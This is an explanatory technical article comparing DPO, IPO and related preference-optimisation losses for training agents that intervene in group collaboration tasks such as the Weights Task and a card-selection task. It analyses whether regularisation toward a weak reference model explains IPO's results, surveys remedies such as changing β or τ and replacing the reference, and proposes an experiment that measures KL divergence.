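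The appendix defines better measures, including the turn at which the majority's choice stops changing, the share of turns on which it moves towards the right answer, and the growth of common ground per turn. Nath and colleagues do not report these separately for DPO and IPO. They do report Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the wording of texts in a collection overlaps, as 0.76 for interventions and 0.56 for the members' replies. This suggests that the interventions were fairly repetitive, but the figure averages over all the agents. Similar wording across different dialogues can also raise it, even if no agent repeats itself within a dialogue.

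### The same comparison with different partners

In another version of this experiment in the dissertation, IPO did better than DPO on the Weights Task. Nath had GPT-4o play all the members of a group and ran each dialogue for about 15 turns. The Weights Task score is the number of correct propositions at the end, out of a possible 37.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | IPO | FAAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Task, cooperative | 7.45 ± 0.10 | 11.76 ± 0.13 | 12.57 ± 0.13 | 14.91 ± 0.14 |
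| Weights Task, resistant | 6.28 ± 0.05 | 8.58 ± 0.08 | 9.73 ± 0.09 | 14.16 ± 0.13 |
| Exact card choice, cooperative | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.05 |
| Exact card choice, resistant | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |

If the Weights Task errors were again calculated as if turns were independent, IPO's lead over DPO with cooperative partners is only about one standard error. But DPO's large lead from the other version is absent here. The partners, the length of the dialogues and the scoring all changed, so we can't tell which changes mattered.

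GPT-4o partners found 12.57 correct propositions with IPO's agent, compared with 7.45 with the SFT model that served as its reference. The partners were the same in both cases, so GPT-4o's capability can't explain the difference. Although its interventions were bland, IPO's agent was clearly doing something that the SFT model did not.

Nath also tested whether the trained interventions caused the groups' progress. The untrained Llama model wrote interventions in response to the members' recorded replies, and GPT-4o then played the group again with those interventions. Groups generally built common ground faster with the trained agents. This comparison probably disadvantages the untrained model, because after the first turn its interventions responded to remarks that the new group had not made.

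### When the trained model receives the interventions

Nath and Krishnaswamy reversed the roles by having the trained models play the group members while a fixed copy of GPT-4o intervened for 15 turns in 100 dialogues per task. They first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to imitate GPT-4o's behaviour as a group member, then used the resulting model as the reference for their own method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), which aims to make a member use good interventions and resist misleading ones.

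ICR uses reinforcement learning with two KL penalties:

maximise E[task reward] − λ₁ × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ₂ × KL(π ‖ π_cf)

The model π_cf has the same parameters as π but is also told that the intervention will not improve its performance. The second penalty discourages the model from changing its answer merely because an intervention sounds authoritative, while the task reward still encourages it to use good advice. Computing this penalty means running the model's existing reply through the altered prompt, which takes one more pass through the model but requires no new text. Of the values tested for λ₂, 0.2 worked best. At 0.01, the model distinguished good interventions from bad ones less well, and at 1 it favoured consistency over solving the task.

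The Weights Task score multiplies the number of agreed propositions by the share that are correct. The last row counts the kinds of card choice that came up in discussion but that no member had proposed at the start. In the versions without dialogue, members stated their beliefs as symbols or fixed choices.

| Measure | Reference | DPO | IPO | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Task, with dialogue | 5.97 ± 0.05 | 9.56 ± 0.09 | 7.64 ± 0.07 | 14.06 ± 0.13 |
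| Weights Task, without dialogue | 6.04 ± 0.07 | 7.60 ± 0.09 | 6.80 ± 0.07 | 10.87 ± 0.13 |
| Partial card score, with dialogue | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.88 ± 0.02 |
| Partial card score, without dialogue | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
| New kinds of card choice, with dialogue | −0.13 ± 0.18 | 2.80 ± 0.19 | 2.87 ± 0.21 | 3.35 ± 0.19 |

Among the three studies' results, those from the Weights Task best support the idea that IPO stayed too close to a weak reference model. In both versions of the task, IPO improved on the reference by only about half as much as DPO did. In the version with dialogue, DPO's lead over IPO would still be more than four standard errors even if the published errors wrongly treated all 15 turns as independent.

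The last row of the table does not fit this explanation. The reference model added no new kinds of card choice on balance, while IPO added almost three, as many as DPO. A model that could not move far from its reference model should have kept this weakness too.

ICR also shows that a penalty for leaving this reference does not by itself prevent good collaboration, since ICR includes one and did best on every measure. The paper offers a theoretical reason for its success, an upper bound on how far an ICR-trained member falls short of the best possible one:

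shortfall ≤ 2γR/(1 − γ)² × (ε + C × Δ)

R is the largest reward per turn, γ discounts later rewards, ε is the error in learning the task, C is a constant and Δ is the KL divergence that the second penalty limits. At γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying the brackets is 180R, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10R. The bound is therefore useful only if the expression in brackets is below about 0.06.

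Nath and Krishnaswamy also tracked how common ground grew during the Weights Task dialogues. For the first three turns, all the models made similar progress on statements that two weights were equal, but only ICR kept improving after that. On statements that two weights differed, the other models levelled off at about a third of ICR's score. This plateau is close to a stall, but it affected both the DPO and IPO models.

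### Whether regularisation held IPO back

None of the three papers attributes IPO's lower scores to its KL regularisation or to a shortage of pairs when discussing the results, and none reports that IPO-trained models looped. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* comes closest, describing the common ground in IPO's groups, like that in the SFT model's, as accurate but "too small to be useful". The explanation that IPO stalled because it stayed too close to its reference model is therefore an inference from the scores.

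The settings in that paper make the inference doubtful. For IPO, the researchers averaged log-probabilities over tokens and used β = 0.1, which had worked best for both methods in validation. The agents' interventions averaged 58 tokens in the card task and 71 in the Weights Task, so for two interventions of typical length, IPO's target of 5 per token corresponds to a total margin of about 290 in the card task and 350 in the Weights Task. A margin that large is enough to reverse almost any wrong ranking in the reference model, and DPO's gradient becomes small long before the margin reaches that size, so the IPO loss itself restrained the model less than the DPO loss did.

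FAAF's results also count against the idea that IPO's finite target kept its agent too close to the reference. In the same paper, FAAF uses a squared loss, averaged log-probabilities, β = 0.1 and the same SFT model as its reference. Its two margins together need to reach only the target that IPO sets for one margin. If such a target were the cause, FAAF's agent should have had the same problem, but groups with that agent found the right cards most often.

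A shortage of pairs is not a convincing explanation for the gap between DPO and IPO either, since both training sets contained more than 50,000 pairs. The card task had few independent judgements, because its 68,618 pairs were made by changing the cards in 6,000 original pairs from 400 dialogues. But the gap was clearest in the Weights Task, whose pairs were not made this way. DPO also used the same pairs as IPO, so a shortage would have to harm IPO more, although IPO's finite target should make it less sensitive to scarce labels.

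The low learning rate may nevertheless have kept both models close to the reference. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about one-twentieth of what Hugging Face's 2026 guide suggests for adapters. DPO and IPO each ran for 3,000 updates of 32 pairs, about 1.4 passes over the card pairs and 1.7 over the Weights Task pairs. With Adam, 3,000 updates at that rate could change each adapter parameter by at most about 0.0015.

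If the margins stayed small, neither target had much effect, and something else caused the gap between DPO and IPO. One possible cause is length averaging, which changes updates from the first step. IPO gives a token in a 30-token intervention twice the weight of one in a 60-token intervention, whereas DPO weights them equally. This could have changed the length or wording of IPO's interventions without keeping them any closer to the reference. The paper reports lengths averaged over all the agents, so its results cannot confirm this. Testing it would require comparing DPO with a version of IPO that uses summed log-probabilities.

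The KL divergence from the reference would show whether IPO's agent moved less than DPO's, but Nath and colleagues do not report it.

### The modified-action explanation

Nath and colleagues instead attribute the weaknesses of DPO and IPO to partners changing a suggestion before acting on it, which neither loss takes into account. As a step in their proof, they show that an IPO-trained model can be written as the solution to a step-by-step decision problem, extending an earlier result for DPO.

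The losses do omit the partners' behaviour, π_C, but the labels can still carry information about it. GPT-4o scored each intervention after playing the group's response to it. Suppose R(s, a) is the value of action a once it takes effect in state s. An intervention a′ is then worth

r(s, a′) = Σ π_C(a|s, a′) × R(s, a)

where the sum runs over the actions that the partners might take in response. An agent that maximises the average of r also maximises the value of what actually happens on that turn, even though its loss does not include π_C. If groups usually turn a vague hint about odd numbers into the wrong card choice, GPT-4o should give that hint a low score, and DPO and IPO should both learn to avoid it. Nath and Krishnaswamy allow for this in their own theorem, which exempts cases where the reward fully captures the effect of an intervention.

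The labels capture only part of that effect because they cover only the partners' next response, and those partners were played by GPT-4o, which was told to use interventions if relevant. Partners played by GPT-4o-mini, or told to resist, may change a suggestion in other ways. The modified-action explanation can therefore account for a drop in an agent's performance with new partners.

The experiments support this prediction only in part. In the dissertation, resistant partners lowered the Weights Task score by 27 per cent with DPO and 23 per cent with IPO, but by only 5 per cent with FAAF. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, groups with DPO or IPO did slightly better on the exact card choice when partners resisted and agreed on about half as many wrong propositions, but their partial card scores fell.

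The explanation also doesn't account for FAAF's success. Nath and colleagues write that FAAF models how partners reinterpret interventions, but its loss contains only the probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. Like the DPO and IPO losses, it omits π_C. FAAF may do better because of its second margin or its training settings, but neither gives it a model of how partners will respond.

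The explanation applies to both DPO and IPO, so it could account for a gap between them only if partners changed the two agents' suggestions to different degrees, for example because IPO's were vaguer. On the last turn of the card task, the researchers asked each simulated member whether the intervention agent had influenced its decision. Those answers could help test this, but the paper does not report them for each method.

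## Ways to free a model from a weak reference

The collaboration experiments do not show whether a weak reference limited the performance of the IPO-trained models. A developer who suspects this problem can weaken the regularisation, improve the reference, replace it during training, or change the preference pairs or the loss. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from mathematics problems, summarisation and single-turn chat, so their effect on a group is less certain than their effect on an individual model.

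### Lowering the coefficient

The easiest remedy is to retrain with a smaller β or τ. The developer trains several models differing only in this coefficient, runs each in complete dialogues with the kind of partners it will work with, and keeps the one whose groups do best. Scores on single replies can mislead. Among the agents trained to stop repeating tool calls, the one with the smallest β gave up after about two actions, a failure that appears only when an agent works through a whole task.

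IPO needs its own sweep of τ, separate from DPO's. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* tried five values between 0.1 and 10 for both IPO and DPO on a summarisation task, with pairs drawn from the model during training. The two behaved similarly at small values, but IPO's results fell much faster as τ rose. The best value was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. At τ = 5, IPO's target margin is only 0.1, so reusing DPO's best setting would have kept the IPO-trained model very close to its reference.

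Most of the effort goes into running enough dialogues. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 40 to 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about 385 dialogues for each setting. Nath and colleagues ran 50 per condition. Checking the margins first can make these dialogues unnecessary, since a training run that needs more updates will gain little from a smaller coefficient.

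### Improving the supervised model first

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to solve mathematics problems over up to six turns, in which the model could write Python code and read the output. It used a multi-turn form of DPO on pairs of the model's own correct and incorrect solutions. One experiment varied how much supervised training Gemma 1.1 7B received before DPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics).

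| Supervised training | Rounds of DPO | GSM8K, before and after DPO | MATH, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 updates | 1 | 50.8 → 57.8 | 23.7 → 27.9 |
| 1 pass | 3 | 75.1 → 80.6 | 41.1 → 46.7 |
| 2 passes | 3 | 75.3 → 82.4 | 44.0 → 49.8 |
| 3 passes | 3 | 77.5 → 83.9 | 46.1 → 51.2 |

DPO added 5.5 to 7.1 points on GSM8K in every case, so the model with only 100 supervised updates finished almost 20 points below the best supervised model's score before DPO.

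A second result helps to explain why. When models had more than 16 attempts at each problem, they solved about the same share before and after preference training. DPO had made correct solutions more frequent without enabling the models to solve new problems.

A developer can test the reference model by sampling 30 interventions from it at a point where a group is stuck. A useful kind of intervention with a probability of 10 per cent per sample has a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of 1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance. If many such points yield nothing useful, better examples for supervised training are likely to help more than a smaller β.

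Whether adding the likelihood term to DPO helps also depends on how much supervised training the model has had. The term raised the GSM8K score after one round from 57.8 to 61.0 for the model with 100 supervised updates, but lowered the final score from 83.9 to 81.7 for the model with three passes.

More supervised training does not always help. Xiong and colleagues contrast their results with those for Zephyr, whose developers found that more than one pass of supervised training made the chat model worse after long DPO training. Good examples are also hard to obtain. The mathematics models learned from 510,000 solutions that another model generated, whereas people in the card task seldom asked probing questions.

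### Replacing the reference between rounds

A developer can also train in rounds and use the model from each round as the reference for the next. Suppose the original reference gives a reply that advances the task with probability 0.1 and a stalling reply with probability 0.9, and everyone prefers the first. At τ = 1, IPO's target is a 0.5 increase in the log-odds of the better reply relative to the reference. This target stays the same in later rounds if the reference is fixed, whereas updating the reference allows each round to add another 0.5.

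Chen and colleagues also analyse partial replacement, in which the next reference is proportional to π^α × π_ref^(1−α). Here π is the current model, π_ref is the original reference, and α runs from 0 (no replacement) to 1 (full replacement). With two replies, the margin m over the original reference changes in each round to

m_next = αm + (p − ½)/τ

where p is the share of people who prefer the better reply. If α is below 1, the margin settles at (p − ½)/(τ(1 − α)), as if the developer had multiplied τ by 1 − α. The table gives the probability of the advancing reply if every round reaches its target.

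| Rounds | Fixed reference | α = 0.5 | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| 5 | 15% | 23% | 58% |
| 10 | 15% | 23% | 94% |

The mathematics experiments compared a fixed reference with full replacement over three rounds of DPO.

| Reference | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before DPO | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
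| Replaced each round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Replaced each round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Replaced each round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

Replacing the reference gave clearly better results at β = 0.1. The smallest β brought the largest gain in the first round, but the model then lost variety and supplied less useful pairs for later rounds, so choosing β after one round would have been a mistake.

The limit on how far a model can move from its reference does not fully explain the poor result with a fixed reference. The run that replaced the reference scored 81.5 on GSM8K after the first round, when its reference was still the supervised model. The fixed-reference run should have reached a similar score at that stage, but it finished at 79.9. Either the later rounds made it worse or results vary considerably between runs.

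Xiong and colleagues suspect that replacing the reference worked because checking a final answer gives a more accurate reward than the usual judgements of chat replies. Labels for interventions are less reliable than such checks, and replacing the reference repeatedly accumulates their errors. If a judge wrongly prefers praise to a useful question in 52 per cent of comparisons, one round of IPO at τ = 0.1 adds 0.2 to the log-odds of praise, but 20 rounds add 4 if the reference is replaced after each one.

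Chen and colleagues prove that full replacement eventually gives all the probability to the best reply when preferences rank the replies consistently enough. Partial replacement prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come very close to it if α is near 1, τ is small, or most of the compared replies come from the current model. Starting from a more varied reference doesn't prevent this. In a dialogue, such a model would tend to repeat its most probable intervention whenever the group ignored it, so a remedy meant to prevent stalls could cause the dialogue to loop.

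Circular preferences create a different problem. Suppose three replies beat each other in a circle, each with a win rate of ½ + a, and a share λ of the replies for comparison comes from the current model. Near the even mixture of the three replies, the model oscillates from round to round if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

If each reply wins 75 per cent of its comparisons and all replies come from the current model, training at τ = 0.1 is unstable even with a fixed reference. At τ = 0.2, training is stable near the even mixture as long as α is below about 0.69. Fully replacing the reference makes training unstable at any τ.

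To test these predictions, the researchers built preferences among four replies from human ratings and calculated the results of 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. Larger values of α and smaller values of τ generally increased oscillation and concentration. Only 118 of the sets contained circular preferences, while 4,924 had a strongly consistent order, so concentration is probably the more common danger. They also found both problems in repeated DPO.

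### Collecting pairs from the current model

Replacing the reference usually goes together with collecting new pairs, but a developer can do the second without the first. In online training, the current model writes two replies to each prompt, a judge compares them, and the loss uses the result. Online IPO keeps the squared loss and the fixed reference. Its solution satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( p(y ≻ π)/τ )

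This resembles the solution for ordinary IPO, except that each reply's reward is now its win rate against the trained model itself. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that the solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two models. Each model is rewarded for writing the reply that the judge prefers and receives a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. At the equilibrium, neither can do better by changing alone. On average, online IPO makes the same update as self-play, where a model trains against a copy of itself.

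In the earlier example with three replies, reply 1 narrowly beat both of the others, but ordinary IPO made reply 2 the most likely because reply 2 beat reply 3 by a wide margin. In online IPO, reply 2 gains less from that win because the model seldom writes reply 3. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities of the three replies are 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06, so reply 1, which wins every direct comparison, becomes the most likely.

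In the summarisation experiment, a 770-million-parameter model trained with online IPO beat one trained with online DPO in 60.8 per cent of comparisons, as judged by another language model. The standard deviation between runs was 3.8 points. Online versions of both losses did much better than offline ones, but the researchers note that the task favoured online training because the starting model could already write good summaries.

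Online training can reward only the replies that a model sometimes writes, so a model that starts from a weak reference may struggle to find a question it almost never asks. More attempts can help. In the mathematics experiments, raising the number of attempts per problem from six to 30 increased the share of problems covered in the first round from 60 to 92.5 per cent, and the final GSM8K score from 82.0 to 83.9. Taking a third of the attempts from the previous round's model also raised the final MATH score from 49.5 to 51.2.

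Each new pair needs a judgement, which is easy when a program can check the answer. For an intervention, the judge would also have to predict or simulate the group's response. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* extends the game to all the steps of a conversation, so a reply can earn credit for what happens later.

### Changing how the reference enters the loss

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, replace the reference with information from the preference pairs. They call the source of the preferred replies the winning policy, π_w, and the source of the rejected ones the losing policy, π_l. Their objective penalises distance from π_w and also lowers the reward for replies that π_l would be likely to write. Its solution is

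π(y|x) ∝ ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

The ratio π_w/π_l replaces π_ref in DPO's solution. Nobody has direct access to either policy, so the researchers train a second model, a discriminator, to estimate the probability d that a reply came from π_w rather than π_l. The ratio is then d/(1 − d).

IRPO's loss has the same form as DPO's, but it measures the margin from the discriminator's log-odds instead of the reference model's. If the discriminator gives the question about the 9 a value of 0.8 and the easy agreement 0.2, the margin is zero only when the model makes the question 16 times as likely as the agreement. DPO's margin would already be zero at the start of training, even with a reference that made the agreement nine times as likely as the question. IRPO therefore pushes the model harder on pairs that a weak reference would have ranked wrongly.

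The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. The last column is for a version of IRPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | IPO | IRPO | IRPO, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, first dataset | 22.9 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, second dataset | 22.9 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 48.3 | 52.3 |
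| Mistral 7B Base, after SFT | 7.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.0 | 25.4 | 19.8 | 28.1 | 28.0 |

With the Mistral base model, which had by far the lowest score before training, standard IRPO did worse than DPO, and only the averaged version did better. IRPO should have helped this model most if its main benefit were freedom from a weak reference. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, DPO did at least as well as both versions of IRPO in three of the four settings after a correction for style.

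IRPO took 3.7 hours per run, compared with 2.0 for DPO, because it also trains the discriminator. It might improve the collaboration models only slightly. Nath and colleagues trained their reference on only the preferred interventions, so it was already an attempt to imitate the winning policy. IRPO would add the contrast with the losing interventions and would depend less on how well an eight-billion-parameter model had learned to imitate the preferred ones.

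### Training on longer stretches of dialogue

The remedies so far can all use pairs of single replies, but a label for one turn is weak evidence of whether the group eventually finds the answer. One can instead compare two complete dialogues that start from the same point. In the multi-turn DPO of Xiong and colleagues, the margin sums the log-ratios for all the model's own turns and leaves out messages from outside, such as the output of its code. Including those messages in the loss lowered the final scores from 83.9 to 81.7 on GSM8K and from 51.2 to 48.9 on MATH. A developer who trains on group dialogues should likewise leave the partners' words out of the loss.

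Partners cause a further difficulty because their responses are partly random. The researchers show that, for the best model, the value of a dialogue is

β × Σ log( π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s₁) + Σ [ V(s_{t+1}) − E V(s_{t+1}) ]

Here a_t is the model's reply in state s_t, and V is the best model's expected value from a given state, after subtracting the KL penalty. V(s₁) cancels when two dialogues start from the same state. The last sum measures luck, which is how much better or worse off than expected the model was after each outside response. It is zero when the responses come from code that always produces the same output, but not when they come from people or other language models.

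If Ana happened to think of the 9 after a bland intervention and her group succeeded, the loss would credit the intervention. With failure scored as 0 and success as 1, if each of nine responses changes the expected outcome by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 0.3. Correcting for luck requires a separate model to estimate V, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

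Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the KL penalty instead. Their method, DMPO, limits how far the trained model's visits to states and choices of actions differ from the reference's. The log-ratio for turn t, counting from zero, in a dialogue of T turns then has the weight

φ(t, T) = (γ^t − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T)

where γ discounts later turns. With γ = 0.9 and ten turns, the weight is 1 for the first turn, 0.47 for the fifth and 0.06 for the tenth. This suits stalls that begin early and then reinforce themselves, but it would teach the model little about a mistake on turn nine. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that no loss can optimise the objective exactly in every multi-turn environment.

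"Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents" (DMPO) argues that its new penalty helps an agent recover from a mistake by favouring actions that lead back to familiar states. Those states are good when they come from expert demonstrations. But if the reference model often stalls, the familiar states include stalled dialogues, and DMPO might preserve the problem the developer wants to remove.

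Segment-level DPO (SDPO), from 2025, trains on the key stretch of a conversation instead of one turn or the whole of it. Its developers reported that it did better than other forms of DPO on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which agents pursue social goals in conversation. Training on a segment gives credit to fewer lucky or irrelevant turns, but someone has to identify where the dialogue went wrong. For Ana and Ben, a natural segment would start when they settled on U and 8 and end when somebody mentioned the 9.

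### What strong regularisation protects

Weakening the reference's influence is risky when the preference signal is wrong. Suppose a useful question is worth 1 point and empty praise 0, but the judge gives the question 1 point and the praise 2. If the reference chooses each half the time, the reference's replies are worth 0.5 points on average. The exact solution of the regularised objective lowers this average to 0.45 at β = 5, 0.27 at β = 1 and almost zero at β = 0.1. The collaboration data contains such errors, including the intervention that GPT-4o scored 10 out of 10 although it left the group with the same wrong answer.

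Training can also damage other skills. Jang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after training with DPO, IRPO and SimPO, another method without a reference model.

| Test | Before training | DPO | SimPO | IRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 62.4 | 58.1 | 54.6 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.1 | 51.2 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 10.9 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

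All three methods reduced performance on every test. DPO lost the least performance on logic puzzles but the most in mathematics, so including a reference in the loss was not enough to protect the model's skills. These runs don't show how much performance a stronger KL penalty would have preserved.

Instability is a third reason for caution. In the mathematics experiments, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ destroyed the model's reasoning after a few updates, while rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked. Asadi's *C2-DPO* addresses a related problem, DPO's tendency to make both replies in a pair less likely. The method limits how much probability can move between the preferred and rejected replies relative to the reference, and models trained with it outperformed those trained with ordinary DPO.

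*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, compares the stability over many steps of DPO, a related contrastive method and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. The tasks were moving through a grid and sharing control of a racing car. The contrastive methods could make the model worse when the rejected examples were not truly bad, and they were poor at recovering several different ways of succeeding. Adding behaviour cloning, which trains the model to imitate example actions, made GRPO more robust in some of the multi-turn settings.

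This supports keeping some anchor, although behaviour cloning ties a model to examples, not necessarily to its starting point. With good examples, a developer could so gain stability without preserving a weak reference's habits. The warning about rejected examples also applies to the Weights Task, where rejected interventions averaged 6 out of 10 and many may have been reasonable.

### A test that could separate the explanations

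To find out whether closeness to a weak reference causes stalls, an experiment has to measure that closeness. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole conversations equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn:

KL(conversations) = E[ Σ KL(π ‖ π_ref) at state s_t ]

The average is over conversations that the trained model takes part in. The partners' probabilities cancel because the partners behave the same way with both models. Researchers can therefore run ordinary dialogues, add up the log-ratios for the trained model's own replies, and average the totals.

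The experiment would start from the same supervised model for both losses and train it with DPO and IPO at five or more coefficients each, using summed log-probabilities throughout. Researchers would then plot group success against measured KL divergence and compare the two losses at equal divergence rather than at equal β and τ.

Repeating the sweep with weaker and stronger supervised models as references, and with, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 preference pairs, would test the explanations, since each predicts a different pattern. Keeping the number of updates equal across dataset sizes would separate the effect of having more pairs from that of training for longer.

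| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| IPO stays too close to a weak reference | Groups with IPO improve as its divergence rises, the gap with DPO closes at equal divergence, and a better reference narrows the original gap |
| Something else in the loss or software matters | A gap remains at equal divergence |
| There are too few pairs | More pairs help at the same divergence and number of updates |
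| Training concentrates probability on a few replies | Repeated turns become more common as divergence rises |
| Partners change the model's suggestions | The gap between the losses changes when the partners do |

The researchers should count successes and repetitions separately. A turn should count as repeated only if it restates an earlier intervention and the group adds no new card, reason or correct proposition in response. They should also record how long each stall lasts.

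Two models can diverge equally from the reference but change in different ways. One might have learned to ask about neglected cards and the other to write longer sentences. The two models also lead their groups into different states, so researchers should also measure divergence on a fixed set of dialogue contexts and read some of the replies that changed most.

The full design combines two losses, five coefficients, three references and three dataset sizes, so it would need 90 models. At 385 dialogues each, that is about 35,000 dialogues. A first stage with one reference and one dataset size would need only ten models and 3,850 dialogues. If DPO and IPO give the same success at equal divergence in that stage, researchers could continue with one loss and halve the remaining work.
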